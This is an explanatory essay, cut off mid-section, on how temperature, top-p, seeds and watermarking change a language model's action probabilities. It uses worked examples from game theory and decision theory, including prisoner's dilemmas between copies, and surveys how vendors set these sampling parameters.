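# Sampling temperature and mixed strategies: which probabilities count as a language model's own policy?

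## What happens between a model's scores and the action it takes?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate, much simpler software then turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. That software's best-known setting, temperature, controls how predictable the draw is. Game theorists use the term "mixed strategy" for choosing an action by a random draw with fixed odds for each action.

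A language model asked whether it will cooperate with a stranger may cooperate two times in three at one temperature and nearly always at another, even though the model and the prompt are the same. It is therefore unclear whether "two times in three" describes the model, the temperature setting or the combination of the two. The question is harder if the stranger is another run of the same model. Few authors have addressed this directly, but the mathematics of sampling, game theory and decision theory each supply part of an answer.

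### From scores to a token

Suppose a model has just read a prompt that asks it to cooperate or defect. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training fixed, convert the prompt into one score per token. Engineers call these scores logits. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and only the gaps between scores matter. To get probabilities out of them, the software applies a function called softmax. Mistral AI's *Temperature*, a guide from the French model developer, gives it with the temperature T built in:

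$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{y_k/T}}$$

Here y_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. At T = 1 the temperature has no effect.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that only three tokens are in contention: "Cooperate" with a score of 2, "Defect" with a score of 1, and "Well" with a score of 0, which would open a longer answer. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so at T = 1 the probabilities come to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The same three scores give quite different odds under other settings:

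| Setting | "Cooperate" | "Defect" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, nothing cut off | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Greedy decoding (T = 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |

Halving the temperature doubles every gap between scores and makes the most likely token more likely, while doubling it halves the gaps and makes the probabilities more equal. How much an action's probability can change depends on its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, which T divides. No positive temperature changes the ranking of the tokens. "Cooperate" stays the most likely token at both T = 0.5 and T = 50, though its lead is tiny at T = 50.

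A temperature of zero needs separate treatment because the scores can't be divided by zero. In that case, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, skips the random draw and returns the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding, and "temperature 0" is shorthand for it.

The last row of the table comes from a different kind of setting, which removes tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) defines top-p, or nucleus sampling, as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a threshold, so the number kept varies with the shape of the distribution. In the example, "Cooperate" and "Defect" together hold 91.0%, which exceeds a threshold of 0.9, so top-p removes "Well". The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative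 Decoding* (2025) calls renormalizing. This raises the probability of cooperation from 66.5% to 73.1%, although the model's scores have not changed.

*A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) credits temperature to Ackley and colleagues (1985), top-k to Fan and colleagues (2018) and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues (2020). It treats all three as transformations of a trained model's next-token distribution.

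When an operator (the person or business that deploys the model) combines temperature with a cut-off such as top-p, the order matters, so two services using the same weights and settings could give the model different odds of cooperating. vLLM applies temperature first and the cut-off afterwards. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the reverse order, though it is a guide for users and may simplify what Google's code does. In its example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, so C is removed and temperature then affects the choice between A and B. For the three scores above, with T = 2 and top-p = 0.9, applying temperature first gives "Cooperate" and "Defect" a combined probability of only 81.4%, so all three tokens remain and the probability of cooperation is 50.6%. Applying the cut-off first removes "Well" before temperature flattens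 the distribution, and the probability of cooperation is 62.2%.

vLLM can also change the scores before it applies temperature or the cut-offs. It can forbid certain tokens, restrict the answer to an approved list, or lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. It also lets an operator add a fixed amount, up to 100 points, to the score of any token. An operator who adds 100 to "Defect" in the example will get "Defect" practically every time, whatever scores the model computed. Nobody would describe that as the model's policy. Temperature is a milder intervention at the same point in the pipeline, which is part of why its status is hard to settle.

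The last step is to draw a token at random. The probabilities can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, "Cooperate" takes the stretch from 0 to 0.665, "Defect" the stretch from there to 0.910, and "Well" the rest. The software generates a number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose stretch it lands in, so 0.72 gives "Defect". Working code often uses faster arithmetic that yields the same odds. The number comes from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. vLLM lets the operator supply a seed or leave it out, while Modular's model-serving software fills in an unpredictable random value by default.

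The token then joins the text, the weights produce new scores for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The sampler can therefore influence a decision before it is final. If the model reasons before it answers, an early draw can change the reasoning, and the scores for the final word will depend on that reasoning.

### Three distributions

The pipeline contains more than one thing that a person might mean by "the model's probabilities".

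The raw distribution is the set of next-token probabilities that softmax gives at T = 1 with no tokens cut off. It depends only on the weights and the text so far. The deployed distribution is the set of probabilities that the software samples from after applying temperature, top-p and any other settings. It depends on the sampling code and the operator's settings as well as the scores the weights produce. The seed is part of neither distribution, because it determines which token is drawn without changing the probabilities.

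Operators often want to know how likely a generated token was, so serving software can report log-probabilities, which are probabilities on a logarithmic scale. Engineers have had to choose whether to compute these from the original scores or the altered ones. By default, vLLM computes them from the original scores, before any penalty or temperature, and then samples from the altered ones. In the example at T = 0.5, an operator would receive the log-probability for 66.5% beside a "Cooperate" that had an 86.7% chance of appearing. According to a comment in the code, an earlier version of the sampler reported the probabilities it sampled from, which is also a good answer to how likely the token was.

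Neither distribution gives the probability of an action, because many strings besides "Cooperate" can amount to cooperating. The action distribution adds up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to each action. For example, Mistral AI's guide lists the five most likely first tokens from a small model asked to name the best mythical creature in one word. The most likely was "Dragon", and the third was "Drag", which probably also begins "Dragon", so the probability of the answer "dragon" has to include both.

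In the invented example, suppose that 40% of the longer answers beginning with "Well" end in cooperation at T = 1. The model then cooperates directly 66.5% of the time and after a longer answer another 3.6% of the time, for a total of about 70.1%. Setting top-p to 0.9 excludes "Well" as a first token, which raises the total to 73.1%. Changing the temperature has a more complicated effect, because it changes the probabilities for the first token and for every later token of the longer answer.

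Because of this addition, the most likely action may not begin with the most likely token. Suppose a model's raw distribution puts 40% on "Defect", 35% on "Cooperate" and 25% on "Gladly", which always continues into an offer to cooperate. Sampled at T = 1, the model cooperates 60% of the time. Under greedy decoding it always defects, because "Defect" is the most likely single token. Temperature can therefore change which action is most likely, even though it never changes the order of the tokens. The raw and deployed distributions each imply a distribution over actions, and the most likely action may differ between the two.

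The form of a model's answer affects how hard it is to find the action distribution. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), an experimental study of models playing simple games, asked for answers in two forms. In one, the model replied with a single letter, so the action distribution can be read almost directly from the probabilities of the two letters. In the other, the model first wrote out its reasoning, often at length. No one can add up the probabilities of all the texts it might have written, so the practical method is to run the same prompt many times and count how often the model chooses each action.

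### Pure and mixed strategies

In game theory, a pure strategy picks one action for each situation, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. A pure strategy is the extreme case of a mixed one, in which only one action has a positive probability, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mixed Strategy*. Greedy decoding looks like a pure strategy and sampling at T = 1 looks like a mixed one, but whether either resemblance is more than superficial is disputed.

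The usual demonstration that a player may need to mix is matching pennies. Two players each show a coin; player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. A player who always shows heads, and whose opponent finds this out, can lose every round. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a chapter of his game theory textbook, works out what follows. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1 wins with probability

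$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - q + p(2q - 1)$$

Player 1 should never show heads when q is below one half, because the bracket is negative, and should always show heads when q is above one half. p drops out of the formula only when q is exactly one half. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone, is for both to show heads half the time.

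In that equilibrium, player 2 mixes evenly, so player 1 wins half the time with any p, even by playing heads every time. Player 1 stays at one half because player 2 could exploit any other odds. The same structure appears in Foster's real-world examples of tax authorities that audit at random so that evaders cannot plan around them, and shops that hold sales at random so that rivals and shoppers cannot anticipate the price.

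Random sampling is not enough to give a language model a mixed strategy over actions in such games. The model's weights must also give more than one action a substantial probability. Foster ran Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download, at T = 1 with both cut-offs switched off, so that the raw and deployed distributions coincided. The game was a variant of matching pennies with a larger prize for one particular match, and equilibrium still required the player who could win that prize to choose each action half the time. When the model reasoned before answering in that role, it picked the same action in all 40 runs for 65 of the 72 versions of the prompt, even though the software drew every token at random.

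### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Unlike matching pennies, the game that raises the hardest questions about temperature gives players no reason to mix, at least on the standard analysis, but a sampled model may mix anyway.

Copies here are separate runs of the same model weights on the same or equivalent prompts. Two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the first copy's points and then the second's.

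| | Second copy cooperates | Second copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| First copy cooperates | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| First copy defects | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A copy that cooperates loses one point and gives the other copy two. Defecting earns a copy one point more than cooperating, whatever the other copy does, so a textbook player defects with probability 1. Two textbook players get nothing, but they would get one point each if both cooperated.

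Copies run the same computation on the same input, so one copy's decision has some connection with the other's. This complicates the textbook advice, because decision theorists disagree about whether that connection should count. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a dilemma between perfect psychological twins to set out three positions. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which they propose, it should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

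The CDT agent defects against a perfect twin because nothing it does can affect a twin in another room. The EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation would be evidence that the twin cooperated too. The FDT agent also cooperates, because the same reasoning determines both decisions and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

Sampled copies are not perfect twins in this sense. In the example at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9, each copy cooperates with probability 73.1%. If the copies draw independently, they make different choices about 39% of the time, even with the same weights, prompt and settings. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for some randomness of this kind. They write that a nondeterministic agent weakens the interdependence between itself and someone who predicts it without eliminating it, and they compare the pair to two calculators working on the same sum, one of which a cosmic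 ray might strike. Unlike a cosmic ray strike, the amount of randomness in a sampler is chosen deliberately, often by the operator under rules that vary between providers.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises FDT as choosing how all instances of one's decision function should behave, and notes that an FDT agent treats its twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own. This is difficult to apply to a language model because it is not obvious where the model's decision function ends. If it ends at the scores, the sampler is part of the environment, like an unsteady hand. If it includes the sampler, then two runs of the same weights at different temperatures are, strictly speaking, computing different functions.

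When an operator's settings turn a model's scores into a 73-to-27 mix of cooperation and defection, it is unclear whether the model chose that mix or chose something else that the settings then altered. It is also unclear whether a model predicting what its copies will do should attribute to them the raw distribution or the deployed one. The model and its copies share the raw distribution because they share weights, but the deployed distribution determines what the copies actually do, and it depends on settings the model may not know.

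## Who sets the temperature, top-p and seed today?

Operators used to choose the sampling settings for almost every commercial model, but by late 2026, who chooses them depends on the model. Anthropic fixes temperature and the cut-offs on its newer Claude models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own hardware can choose every setting. Someone chatting with a model through a consumer app usually sees no sampling settings.

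### How Anthropic took over the settings

Anthropic narrowed the operator's control in steps, starting with a change to the defaults. Until February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, new prompts in the Console, its website for trying out prompts, defaulted to temperature 0, while the programming interface that products use (the API) defaulted to temperature 1. A developer who tested a prompt in the Console and moved it into a product without changing the settings had tested greedy decoding but deployed random sampling. Anthropic fixed the mismatch by raising the Console's default to 1.

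In May 2025 Anthropic lowered its API's default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, to improve answers and reduce errors when models use software tools. Operators could restore the old value, but for anyone who had never set top-p, the deployed distribution changed while the model stayed the same. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, which accepts a temperature or a top-p value but not both. It applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

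The larger change came with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026. Amazon's cloud business AWS, which resells access to Claude, says in *Claude Opus 4.7* that Opus 4.7 and later models do not support temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic confirms in its guide for developers moving to Claude Opus 5 that the API returns an error if a request to these models sets any of the three to a non-default value. The same rule applies to Sonnet 5. Anthropic advises developers to leave the settings out and steer the model through the prompt instead.

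The rule also covers newer models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* confirms it for that model, released in September 2026. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the October entry for Claude Haiku 5.5 warns that all three settings can cause errors there too. The evidence for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, is less direct. Anthropic now adds a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, to Claude's text. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the watermark may fail on six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) if the operator changes temperature, top-p or top-k. It gives no such warning for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, presumably because operators can't change the settings on them.

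An operator who reaches Claude through an intermediary may not notice that the sampling settings are locked. OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models through one interface, ignores all three settings for Sonnet 5 and gives no warning. The request still succeeds, so an operator who asks for temperature 0 gets Anthropic's default instead.

### Is the locked default the raw distribution?

The deployed distribution equals the raw one only if the temperature is 1 and nothing is cut off or otherwise altered. Anthropic's default appears to set the temperature to 1 but cut off a small part of the distribution. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the only permitted values as 1.0 or unset for temperature and 0.99 or unset for top-p. Since Anthropic rejects every value except the default, the default top-p is evidently 0.99. For the earlier Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists a top-p range from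 0.99 up to but not including 1.0, so customers could loosen the cut-off but not turn it off.

A top-p of 0.99 removes at most 1% of the probability at each token. It keeps all three candidates for the first token in the running example.

Lowering top-p can eliminate rare actions. Suppose a model's raw distribution puts 99.3% on "Cooperate" and 0.7% on "Defect". With top-p at 0.999, the model defects about seven times in a thousand. With top-p at 0.99, "Cooperate" meets the threshold alone, so the model never defects. Anthropic's change to its default in May 2025, from 0.999 to 0.99, would have turned this model's mixed strategy into a pure one.

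Small cuts can also add up over a long answer. If the sampler removed 1% of the probability at each of 100 tokens, only 37% of the answers produced by the raw distribution could still appear. Removing 0.1% would leave 90%. These are worst cases, since the sampler often removes less than the limit. But a model that reasons at length before answering may write thousands of tokens.

Anthropic has not published its sampling code, so outsiders who know the permitted values still can't check the order in which it applies the settings or whether it adjusts the scores in other ways.

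### OpenAI, Google and open weights

OpenAI restricted these settings before Anthropic did. In September 2024, it fixed temperature and top-p at 1 in the preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Those stated settings leave the model's raw distribution unchanged. With GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI accepted a temperature or top-p value only if the operator had turned reasoning off.

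Google let operators set the temperature, but in its November 2025 guide to Gemini 3 it strongly recommended keeping the default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could make the model loop or do worse on hard reasoning tasks. Both companies have released newer models since then, and such rules can change from one release to the next.

No publisher can enforce a temperature on weights that anyone can download. It can only recommend one, and recommendations differ:

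- OpenAI suggested a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025, which gives the raw distribution.
- Alibaba's Qwen team suggested a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 for Qwen3's reasoning mode in April 2025, and warned against greedy decoding because it could cause endless repetition.
- The Chinese developer DeepSeek suggested a temperature of about 0.6 for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, also to prevent repetition.

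None of these recommendations is about how often a model should cooperate, but following them would affect how often it does. For the three scores in the running example, OpenAI's values give "Cooperate" a probability of 66.5%. The Qwen team's values, with temperature applied first, remove "Well" and give "Cooperate" 84.1%.

Publishers often distribute their recommended values in a file alongside the weights, and vLLM uses that file by default, so an operator who changes nothing may be running the publisher's choice. The operator can override these values, which isn't possible with a locked model. Foster could switch off both cut-offs for Gemma 4 31B because its weights are public, but Fable 5.1 offers no way to do this.

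### Seeds and repeatability

Developers promise little about whether a repeated request will return the same answer. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 and Google Cloud offers one for Gemini, but both describe it as a best effort, with no guarantee. Anthropic's guides to its sampling settings cover temperature, top-p and top-k, but not a seed. Some of its customers used temperature 0 to get repeatable answers, but Anthropic now tells them this never guaranteed identical outputs.

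| Model | Who sets temperature and cut-offs | Default | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic | T = 1, top-p = 0.99 | No documented setting |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Operator, using temperature or top-p but not both | T = 1 | No documented setting |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | OpenAI, unless the operator turns reasoning off | T = 1 | No guarantee of identical answers |
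| Google Gemini 3 (November 2025) | Operator, with advice to keep the default temperature | T = 1 | Operator may set one; best effort |
| Open weights run on vLLM | Operator | Often the publisher's recommendation | Operator may set one |

Anthropic's watermark gives the developer some control over the random draw. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a random number normally determines the choice between two suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. Anyone with the key can later check whether a long passage fits the choices the key would have produced. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, the key and the recent tokens produce a pseudorandom seed, the seed produces a score for each candidate token, and the sampler tends to pick candidates with favourable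 scores.

Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are still random for all practical purposes, and Anthropic reports no effect on the content or readability of Claude's text in its internal tests. It adopted the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. OpenAI faces the same law, but its watermarking has focused mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

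Even a watermark that passes quality tests could make copies' choices match more often than the earlier calculation implies. That calculation, in which two copies make different choices 39% of the time, assumed that they draw independently. Two watermarked copies with the same key and the same preceding words would start from the same pseudorandom scores. Over many different passages the key may favour each word about as often as the model's probabilities would, but at one point in a particular prompt it could tilt every copy towards "Cooperate". If the key and the preceding words fully determined every draw, copies given the same prompt would write identical text. Anthropic has not published enough detail to show how close its version comes to that.

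Anthropic describes the affected choices as low-stakes and says the watermark has no effect when only one continuation is right, as with the "4" after "2 + 2 =". But a model may give substantial probability to both "Cooperate" and "Defect", and Anthropic does not explain how its method would distinguish that choice from one between "overcast" and "grey".

### What operators and users can still change

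Operators of locked models can still change the odds of an action, most obviously through the prompt, which changes the scores themselves. Anthropic also offers an effort setting with five levels, from low to max, which controls how much the model reasons and writes. A model that reasons for longer may reach a different conclusion, so effort can change the odds even though it isn't a sampler setting. Anthropic changed each level's token allotment between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

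Anthropic's newer models also no longer accept prefilling, which let operators write the start of Claude's answer. Prefilling helps measure a model's probabilities because it can make the next token the choice itself. Anthropic gives the example of a multiple-choice question whose answer already begins "The best answer is (". The same technique could put a model directly at the point of cooperating or defecting. Fable 5.1 also always reasons before it answers and never returns the full reasoning, so outsiders can only estimate its action distribution from repeated runs.

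An operator can also imitate a lower temperature by running the model repeatedly. If a locked model cooperates in 70% of runs, an operator who runs it five times and acts on the majority answer will cooperate about 84% of the time. The developer still controls the distribution behind each run, but the operator has changed the probability of the final action.

App users can also change the probabilities, though more crudely, by asking for another answer when they dislike the first. If the model cooperates 70% of the time and a user asks once more whenever it defects, the user ends up with cooperation 91% of the time. The company that runs the app is often also the model's developer, and then it chooses the weights, the sampler settings and the instructions that precede the user's message.

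Because the settings are locked, two runs of Fable 5.1 on the same prompt and at the same effort level have the same temperature and top-p, even if unrelated businesses started them. Runs of the same open weights could have different temperatures, and no one could tell from the weights what those temperatures were.

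## How much can the settings change what copies do and earn?

The same open weights can have very different odds of cooperating when run at different temperatures. If a single token determines the choice, a short formula gives the size of the difference. If the model writes several words before choosing, the same change in temperature can move the odds in either direction, and you can't tell which from the raw odds of cooperating. The effect on payoffs also depends on the game. A shift that helps two copies in a prisoner's dilemma can be disastrous for a group of twenty that needs exactly one volunteer.

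Unless a source is named, the figures below are calculations from the sampling formula, not measurements of any model.

### One token, two actions

Suppose that only "Cooperate" and "Defect" are in contention, with scores y_C and y_D. Softmax gives both probabilities the same denominator, which cancels from their ratio. The ratio at temperature T is therefore e raised to the power (y_C − y_D)/T, and its logarithm is (y_C − y_D)/T. At T = 1 the logarithm is just y_C − y_D. The deployed log-odds thus equal the raw log-odds divided by T. With r for the raw probability of cooperating and p for the deployed one:

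$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

If a model's raw probability of cooperating is 70%, its odds are 7 to 3 and its log-odds are 0.847. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds to 1.695, which gives a probability of 84.5%. A temperature of 2 halves them to 0.424, which gives a probability of 60.4%. As the temperature falls towards 0, the log-odds grow without limit and the probability approaches 100%, the same probability as under greedy decoding.

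*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same answer as dividing the scores by T. At T = 0.5, the model's 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and 0.49 out of 0.58 is again 84.5%. Anyone who knows a copy's temperature and its raw probabilities for a one-token choice can therefore work out how likely it is to pick each option, without the scores.

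Mattei and Loureiro also describe tempering geometrically. Among all distributions with a given amount of randomness, the closest to the original is the original at some other temperature, provided the original has a single most likely token and gives every token some chance. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This result is about the best case anyone could make for treating a tempered choice as still the model's own, since tempering changes the raw distribution no more than is needed to reach the required randomness. But a small change by this measure can make a large difference in payoffs, as the Platonia dilemma below shows.

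Changing the temperature has the largest proportional effect on the probabilities of rare actions. A model with a raw 99% chance of cooperating defects once in 100 runs at T = 1, about once in 11 runs at T = 2, and about once in 9,800 at T = 0.5. A test at T = 0.5 could easily miss a defection that is fairly common at T = 2.

### When a cut-off removes an action

Top-p can remove common actions as well as the rare ones described earlier. If the raw probability of cooperating is 70% and top-p is 0.6, "Cooperate" meets the threshold alone, so the model always cooperates, as it would under greedy decoding, even though the temperature is still 1.

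When there are only two possible tokens, top-p sampling removes the less likely one if the other's probability reaches the threshold. A top-p of 0.9 therefore removes any action with a probability of 10% or less, so a model that would defect 8% of the time never defects, while one that would defect 30% of the time still does so at the same rate.

Temperature and top-p can together remove an action that neither would remove alone. For the model with a 70% chance of cooperating, a top-p of 0.8 alone changes nothing, because 70% falls short of the threshold. A temperature of 0.5 alone still leaves a 15.5% chance of defection. But when the sampler applies that temperature first and then top-p, "Cooperate" rises to 84.5% and passes the threshold, so top-p removes "Defect".

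*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) recommends this effect as a remedy for models that slip into the wrong language. In its worked example, with top-p at 0.75, the Chinese word for "fox" has a chance of over 16% of appearing where an English word belongs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the English candidates until they reach the threshold on their own, so the Chinese word can no longer appear. An operator who lowers the temperature for this reason may also remove a minority action.

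The result also depends on whether temperature or the top-p cut-off is applied first. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes temperature first as the usual order. If the cut-off came first, the top-p of 0.8 would keep both actions, and the temperature would then raise cooperation to 84.5% rather than 100%.

### Actions with more than one wording

The log-odds rule applies to actions only if each action has its own single token. Greedy decoding reversed the model's usual choice in the earlier "Gladly" example, and lowering the temperature from 1 toward 0 can reverse such a choice gradually. Suppose "Cooperate" has a raw probability of 40%, while "Defect" and "Refuse" have 30% each and both count as defecting. The model defects 60% of the time at T = 1. Cooperation rises to 47.1% at T = 0.5, 61.2% at T = 0.25, and 100% under greedy decoding.

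A small extension of the rule explains the reversal. Let cooperation have one token with raw probability a, and let defection have n tokens with raw probability b each. The deployed log-odds of cooperation are then

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{a}{b} - \ln n$$

Temperature divides the first term, which compares the individual tokens, but doesn't affect the second, which counts the ways to defect. At high temperatures the count matters more, and the probability of cooperation approaches one in three. At low temperatures the comparison between tokens matters more, so cooperation is more likely than defection because "Cooperate" is the most likely single token. With these numbers, the two actions are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.415.

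Top-p produces a similar reversal. At T = 1 with top-p at 0.6, the software keeps "Cooperate" and only one of the two defecting tokens, and cooperation rises to 57.1%. Which defecting token it keeps depends on how it breaks ties, but the cooperation rate is the same either way.

A second case changes only the wording, so that the two ways of defecting are "I defect" and "I refuse", which share a first token. Each complete answer has the same raw probability as before, 40% for "Cooperate" and 30% for each of the others. But the token "I" has a probability of 60%, and lowering the temperature raises it further. The table gives the chance of cooperation in both cases.

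| Temperature | "Defect" and "Refuse" (different first tokens) | "I defect" and "I refuse" (same first token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47.1% | 30.8% |
| 0.25 | 61.2% | 16.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two models have the same raw action distribution, and their complete answers have the same raw probabilities. Yet under greedy decoding, one always cooperates and the other always defects. So an action's deployed probability depends on where the possible texts diverge, as well as on its raw probability and the temperature.

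Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) give a similar example in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*. A model chooses "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" with probability 30% each, and gives an irrelevant answer the other 10% of the time. An operator lowers the temperature to get fewer irrelevant answers, but because two of the three actions begin with "tap", this also makes those two more likely and "close door" less likely. If the irrelevant answers share one first token, a temperature of 0.5 gives each "tap" action 39.1% and "close door" only 19.6%.

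### Tempering tokens and tempering whole texts

Shih and colleagues call the usual method myopic, because it rescales each token without regard to what could follow. The alternative is to rescale complete texts, by raising each text's probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by a single constant so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the robot example, this would leave the three sensible actions equally likely at every temperature, and the probability of each would approach one third as T fell.

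Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that sampling at a low temperature does this already, and prove that it doesn't. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a compact version of the proof. Write P(x) for the raw probability of a complete text x. The two methods give

$$\text{token by token: } \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t} \qquad\qquad \text{whole text: } \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{Z}$$

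Z is the same for every text, but each Z_t depends on the words written so far. Z_t is the sum we divide by to make the probabilities at position t add up to 1, so different texts have different divisors.

The table's right-hand column shows the effect. At T = 0.5, squaring the raw probabilities gives "Cooperate" a weight of 0.16 and each defecting text a weight of 0.09. Whole-text tempering normalizes these weights, so cooperation gets 0.16 out of 0.34, or 47.1%. Token-by-token tempering also normalizes at the second position for the texts that begin with "I". There, "defect" and "refuse" each have a probability of one half, and the squares sum to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the weight of each text to 0.18, which lowers cooperation to 0.16 out of 0.52, or 30.8%. At low temperatures, the usual token-by-token method therefore gives more weight than whole-text tempering to texts that include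 an uncertain choice of token.

Exact whole-text tempering takes far too much computation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different texts of only 20 tokens, and the constant Z is a sum over all of them. Karan and Du approximate whole-text tempering with a program that writes a draft, picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely each version is under the model's own probabilities. After many rounds, the drafts come close to the whole-text distribution. On a set of mathematics problems, this method, which needs no extra training, nearly matched a version of the model trained further by reinforcement learning, and on a coding test it did better. Shih and colleagues instead retrained models to produce the whole-text distribution directly.

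These results matter to anyone who wants to defend a low-temperature deployment as a more decisive version of the model's own policy. An operator could make the policy more decisive in at least three ways, by tempering the tokens, the complete texts or the actions. For a 40–60 split between cooperating and defecting at T = 0.5, applying the log-odds rule directly to the actions gives 30.8% cooperation, as in the right-hand column, while tempering whole texts gives 47.1% for both models. Ordinary sampling, which tempers tokens, matches one result or the other depending on how the actions happen to be worded. All three methods agree when a single token settles the choice and each action has only one wording. In other cases, tempering tokens takes little compute, but it is hard to think of a principled reason to prefer it.

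Lowering the temperature may not make copies more alike. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with a probability of 51%. After a 0, the second token is nearly certain; after a 1, it is nearly a coin toss. A lower temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, so the second is more often a coin toss, and over some range of temperatures the text as a whole becomes more random. With their numbers, two independent copies write the same text 36.6% of the time at T = 0.5 but only 34.7% of the time at T = 0.1. The effect is small, the model is artificial, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether real language models behave like this, but the example shows that lowering the temperature isn't a reliable way to increase agreement between copies.

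### Reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons before it answers has many more forks than these examples, and temperature acts on every one of them.

Suppose a model reaches "Cooperate" only if it completes a ten-step argument. At each step it has a 90% chance of continuing and a 10% chance of taking a turn that ends in defection. At T = 1 it cooperates 34.9% of the time (0.9^10). At T = 0.5 the chance of continuing at each step rises to 98.8%, which raises cooperation to 88.5%. At T = 2 that chance falls to 75%, and cooperation falls to 5.6%.

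Someone who knew only the 34.9% and applied the log-odds rule to it would predict a fall to 22.3% at T = 0.5, when the rate actually rises steeply. The prediction fails because it treats ten small decisions as one large one. An operator who has measured a reasoning model's cooperation at one temperature therefore has to run the model again to find it at another. A model that tries to predict its copies from its own inclinations has the same problem.

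Real reasoning rarely divides into ten equal steps. Karan and Du cite earlier findings that a few pivotal tokens can strongly influence whether an answer is correct. If choices between actions work similarly, most of a long text could be insensitive to temperature while two or three words determine the choice. Tool use adds more points where runs can diverge. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that, given the same message, may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend escalation in a third. Each action returns different information, which can affect everything the agent does next.

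The log-odds rule still applies directly to the single-letter answers in Foster's experiments, but not to the answers that followed written reasoning.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest case is enough to show how the settings can affect payoffs. Each copy chooses between two options with a single token, and the copies sample independently.

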